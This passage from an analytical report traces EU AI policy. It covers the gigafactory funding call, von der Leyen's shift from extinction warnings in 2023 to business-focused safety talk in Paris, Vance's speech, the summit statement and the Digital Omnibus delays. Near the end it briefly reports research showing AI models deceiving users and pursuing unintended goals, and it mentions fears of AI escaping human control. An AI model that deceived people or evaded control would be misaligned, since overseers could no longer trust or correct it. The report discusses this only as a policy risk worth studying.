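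EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected their gigafactories to open within 18 months of signing. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) put the opening at mid-2028, more than three years after the speech. The Lot 1 sites will probably open later than that, because their bids are now due almost three months later than planned.

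### Objections and the Commission's answers

The most serious doubt is whether Europe has enough customers for the gigafactories. Public buyers will take only part of the capacity, and operators have to sell the rest. EuroHPC lets them sell to hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and exempts the services these companies run there from most of the sovereignty rules. The think tank Open Future sees a contradiction in relying on the companies whose dominance the project is meant to reduce.

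EuroHPC answers that large customers make a site viable in its first years, while operators follow a schedule for bringing in more European users. It also requires a coordinator under European control and checks on all users, including the hyperscalers' own users. These safeguards cover who controls the site and who can use it, but they cannot create European demand. If that demand fails to appear, an operator with loans to repay will have a strong reason to keep its American tenants.

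The chips will be American too. All eleven chips in EuroHPC's list of performance scores come from Nvidia, AMD or Google. EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase and expects European-controlled software by the fourth year of operation. The software goal is realistic, since much of the software can be open source. The Commission has little to offer on chips for now, and a rule excluding American ones would have left the gigafactories with almost nothing to install.

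Access to electricity may determine where the gigafactories are built. At full size, the seven sites would need at least 930 megawatts for computing, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In parts of Europe, a new grid connection for a site that large takes far longer than the 18 months EuroHPC allows for opening. Phase 1 requires only roughly 15 to 50 megawatts per site, which makes the first deadline easier to meet, but the sites would still need the larger connections later.

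The Commission's general defence is that Europe needs the capacity. Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for technology, called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity", as Quartz (2026) reported. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about money. The EU can't legally commit a budget that it has not adopted, and EuroHPC JU acknowledges in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that most of the public funds will come from the next budget. Until that budget is adopted, bidders have to plan for a full-size gigafactory with only a fifth of the EU's contribution secured.

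## Safety: from the warnings of 2023 to Paris

People at the Paris summit used the word "safety" for at least three things. For many AI researchers it means preventing catastrophe, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control. In EU law it mostly means product rules, like those for toys or lifts, which let people trust what they buy. US Vice President JD Vance treated it as an excuse for caution that large companies exploit. Von der Leyen talked about both catastrophe and product rules in 2023, but only about product rules in Paris.

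### The warnings of 2023

In September 2023, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that AI would improve healthcare and productivity but also posed "very real threats" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She quoted a statement, signed by hundreds of AI developers and academics, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She said AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

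She proposed a global framework with three pillars, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The guardrails were mainly the AI Act, which was still a bill. For governance, she wanted a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, like the IPCC, the UN body that summarises climate science for governments. To guide innovation, she would open the EU's supercomputers to AI start-ups and ask companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily before it came into force.

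Seven weeks later she spoke at Bletchley Park. There, von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, compared AI with quantum physics, which had led to nuclear energy and also to the atomic bomb. The comparison sounds more alarming than the lesson she drew from it, which was that scientists must be independent, able to evaluate risks and free to speak about them. She also praised aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong, and cybersecurity, where organisations warn each other of attacks. From these examples she built four pillars:

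1. independent scientists with public funding and access to the best supercomputers, so that they can evaluate AI systems
2. internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing safety
3. reporting and follow-up of every significant incident caused by errors or misuse
4. an international system of alerts from trusted sources

Much of this is about finding faults quickly, because von der Leyen thought complex algorithms "can never be exhaustively tested". She also wanted binding rules, authorities with the power to intervene, and more responsibility for companies as their models became more capable.

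### What was left in Paris

In Paris von der Leyen began by saying that the earlier summits had built "a shared consensus that AI will be safe". This was more reassuring than the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories had acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm. She returned to safety only in a few sentences on public confidence, the AI Act and business, and did not mention extinction, weapons or loss of control. Even her defence of the Act, that it replaces 27 sets of national rules with one, was partly about the cost of doing business.

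Much of the Paris speech was already in von der Leyen's 2023 speeches, although it looks like a change of mind. In September 2023 she called the AI Act "pro-innovation" and offered start-ups access to supercomputers, an early version of the AI factories. In the same speech she promised to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25%, though she was talking about business in general. At Bletchley Park she said that the Act would regulate only high risks and that guardrails "are not barriers". In Paris she still defended the Act, on the same day that Vance attacked European technology rules.

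Parts of her four pillars had also become law by then. The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to dangerous models. It also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control and help with weapons, and to report serious incidents. Her defence of the Act therefore extended to these rules against catastrophe, though she did not mention them.

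France had designed the summit around action, which only partly explains why von der Leyen did not repeat her warnings there. Her September 2023 address had covered farming, migration and the war in Ukraine, and it still warned of extinction. Her policies changed much less than the reasons she gave for them. Apart from the warnings, she dropped the international part of the plan, asking in Paris for neither worldwide testing standards nor a system of alerts.

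### Forecasts of human reasoning

Von der Leyen's forecasts became bolder as her warnings faded. At Bletchley Park, she said she did not know how soon machines would be able to reason, and noted that opinions differed on whether it would happen within five years. In Paris 15 months later, she said some expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, and did not mention those who disagreed.

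In her budget speech of May 2025, von der Leyen said that "we" had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints an open letter that quotes the speech.

The letter, from scientists who wanted her to retract the statement, had 73 signatories when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published it on 10 November 2025, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). After what the signatories called a lengthy process, the Commission had disclosed that it based the forecast on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The signatories dismissed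 these as marketing. The Irish Council also accused her of helping to inflate a speculative bubble, according to The National (2025).

The signatories were right about the evidence. Statements from three people who sell AI models or the chips for them are a poor basis for planning a public budget, and the Commission could have asked independent scientists. But the 2026 verdict of the AI Office's experts on the best models suggests that the forecast has held up much better than its sources would lead one to expect. Von der Leyen never defined "human reasoning", so nobody can say exactly when a model would have met her standard.

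The Commission also accepted Amodei's forecast of fast progress but not the conclusion he drew from it. In a statement Anthropic published on the Paris summit, Amodei wrote that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and concluded that governments should put the risks at the top of the next summit's agenda. Von der Leyen had reasoned in much the same way in 2023, when she said that fast progress left little time to guide the technology. In Paris she expected even faster progress but concluded only that Europe had to accelerate.

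### Vance's argument

Vance (2025) opened his speech, transcribed in full in *Remarks*, by telling the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries; excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off; AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and it should make workers more productive without replacing them.

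He argued against safety rules partly on grounds of competition. He said that compliance is costly for small firms, and that the people who demand the strictest regulation are "very often" those who already lead the market. When a dominant company asks for a safety rule, he argued, governments should ask whether it would help the public or the company. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

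It is fair to ask whether a company that lobbies for regulation would benefit from it, but a rule can suit a large company and also protect the public. The large companies in Paris did not all want more rules, either. Altman told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*), while Amodei wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data objected that Vance had championed competition and workers' voices, "the very things regulation is needed for" (Computer Weekly, *AI Action Summit*).

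Near the end of his speech, Vance said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI with such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. He also promised to keep American AI and chips from hostile governments. These remarks were about who controls AI, and he did not discuss whether people might lose control of it.

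### Where the two speeches agree and differ

Von der Leyen and Vance agreed on more than the talk of a transatlantic rift suggests. Both described AI mainly as an opportunity, wanted small firms to be able to compete with large ones, called for more infrastructure and promised lighter rules, and neither mentioned extinction. Fortune's headline on Adamson and Madhani's story mistakenly credits Vance with von der Leyen's line "We have to cut red tape and we will". The story itself makes clear that the line is hers, and the words don't appear in the transcript of Vance's speech.

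Von der Leyen and Vance disagreed about what rules do to a market. Von der Leyen argued that people won't use AI they don't trust, so safety rules help business as long as they are simple. Vance saw mostly costs. His European examples were the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He objected to excessive regulation of AI in general but never named the AI Act. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a favourable commentary from an American think tank, describes his speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precaution.

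Vance and von der Leyen also differed on who should lead in AI. He promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, while she said that leadership was still open and that Europe could have a share of it.

### The summit statement

All the member states' delegations had voted to endorse the summit statement by 6 February, five days before the two speeches, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Neither speech could therefore have changed the EU's position on the statement.

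The signatories made safety one of seven priorities for AI, which should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". In a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", they praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised further work on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They did not repeat the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm, but they reaffirmed a plan for an independent international scientific panel on AI under the UN, which is close to what von der Leyen had proposed in 2023.

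Sources differ on the number of signatories. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO and Hugging Face, but it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Computer Weekly and Climate Action both counted 61 countries. Some countries probably signed after the first lists came out. Both published lists include China.

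The United States did not say exactly why it refused, according to *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025), though Vance's complaints about regulation and ideology give a good idea. A British government spokesman gave a different explanation, saying that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" on national security, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). On that account, the United Kingdom refused partly because the statement dealt too weakly with danger.

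Tennison wondered whether the British government was simply trying to please President Trump and American investors. Within days the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as Stanford HAI reported. The new name fits the government's stated concern with national security, but it would also have pleased the Trump administration, so it doesn't settle Tennison's question.

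### What researchers and companies said

Researchers who worry about catastrophe were angry. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that leaders needed to take the major risks of AI "much more seriously" and that the summit had missed the opportunity, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Amodei also called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign the statement. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, then blamed the refusals to sign on the text's weakness, although Vance's speech suggests that the Americans, at least, had other reasons.

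The statement said little about catastrophic risks or product rules, and it also disappointed people who worry more about everyday harms. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that it did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained to Computer Weekly that it contained no tools for holding technology companies accountable.

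The critics also objected to the programme. At the Seoul summit, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the organisers left no place for a follow-up, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes how they also moved the International AI Safety Report, a summary by about 100 scientists of the evidence on risks, to a side event. The report was the nearest thing yet to the IPCC for AI von der Leyen had asked for, but she didn't mention it in her speech.

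Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had answered such complaints beforehand. She said the organisers were broadening the conversation to include jobs, the environment and the benefits of AI. Companies had already made plenty of safety commitments, she said, so the organisers would streamline those rather than seek new ones. She also said of AI escaping human control that there was "no evidence of that risk today".

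Broadening the agenda was reasonable, since the Bletchley Park summit had neglected most of these subjects. But the claim about evidence went too far. In his statement on the summit, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic's own research had shown that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals if developers don't train them very carefully. Experiments like these are evidence that the risk of AI escaping control deserves study, though they don't prove that it will happen.

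An opinion article in Tech Policy Press welcomed the change, calling the risks that had dominated the earlier summits far-fetched. Its only criticism was that the United States and the United Kingdom had not signed, which it called "a missed opportunity" because their signatures could have confirmed the move away from such risks.

Most company heads were cheerful. Google's Sundar Pichai told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Altman told Axios that the energy was very different from the earlier meetings. OpenAI executives said that government leaders privately cared more about getting data centres built in their countries than about safety. Von der Leyen's speech fitted this mood, with a €200 billion investment plan and only a few sentences on safety.

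### The promise to cut red tape

The Commission began to act on the promise the same day. Its 2025 work programme, dated 11 February, listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw, and the Commission formally withdrew it later that year. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people harmed by AI to win compensation. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of lawmakers agreeing on it. Vance's speech can hardly have been the cause, since the Commission must have prepared the list before he spoke.

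A larger change followed on 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its main effect on the AI Act would be to postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission argued that companies could not comply properly without technical standards, which were late. It wanted to delay the duties until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

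In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement that turned those two limits into fixed dates. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, so the package added a restriction as well as loosening rules. The deal left less than three months for formal adoption before the original deadline.

The delay affects the product safety rules that von der Leyen had defended in Paris as a way to earn people's trust. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of the most capable models, which had applied since August 2025. The rules closest to her 2023 warnings therefore stayed on schedule, although she had stopped talking about the dangers they address.

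### Her return to the subject in 2026

By the summer of 2026 von der Leyen was speaking about risk again, though in narrower terms. The US order of 12 June, which cut foreign nationals off from some of the best AI models, applied to Anthropic. The company's model Mythos 5 could find unknown weaknesses in software and combine them without human help, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Days after the order, at the G7 summit in Evian, von der Leyen said AI had immense potential but also carried risks for free, democratic societies, as ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reported.

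Her main request there was for access to AI models. She said Europe and the United States used each other's technology and had connected financial systems, so it was in both sides' interest that people and companies "can safely use the best AI models". Safety here meant security against attacks and a reliable supply, which are more serious concerns than the consumer confidence of the Paris speech but much less serious than human extinction.

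The Commission was also preparing to use its powers. On 31 July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission had a new team of 38 officials to deal with AI risks. Two days later, it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act.
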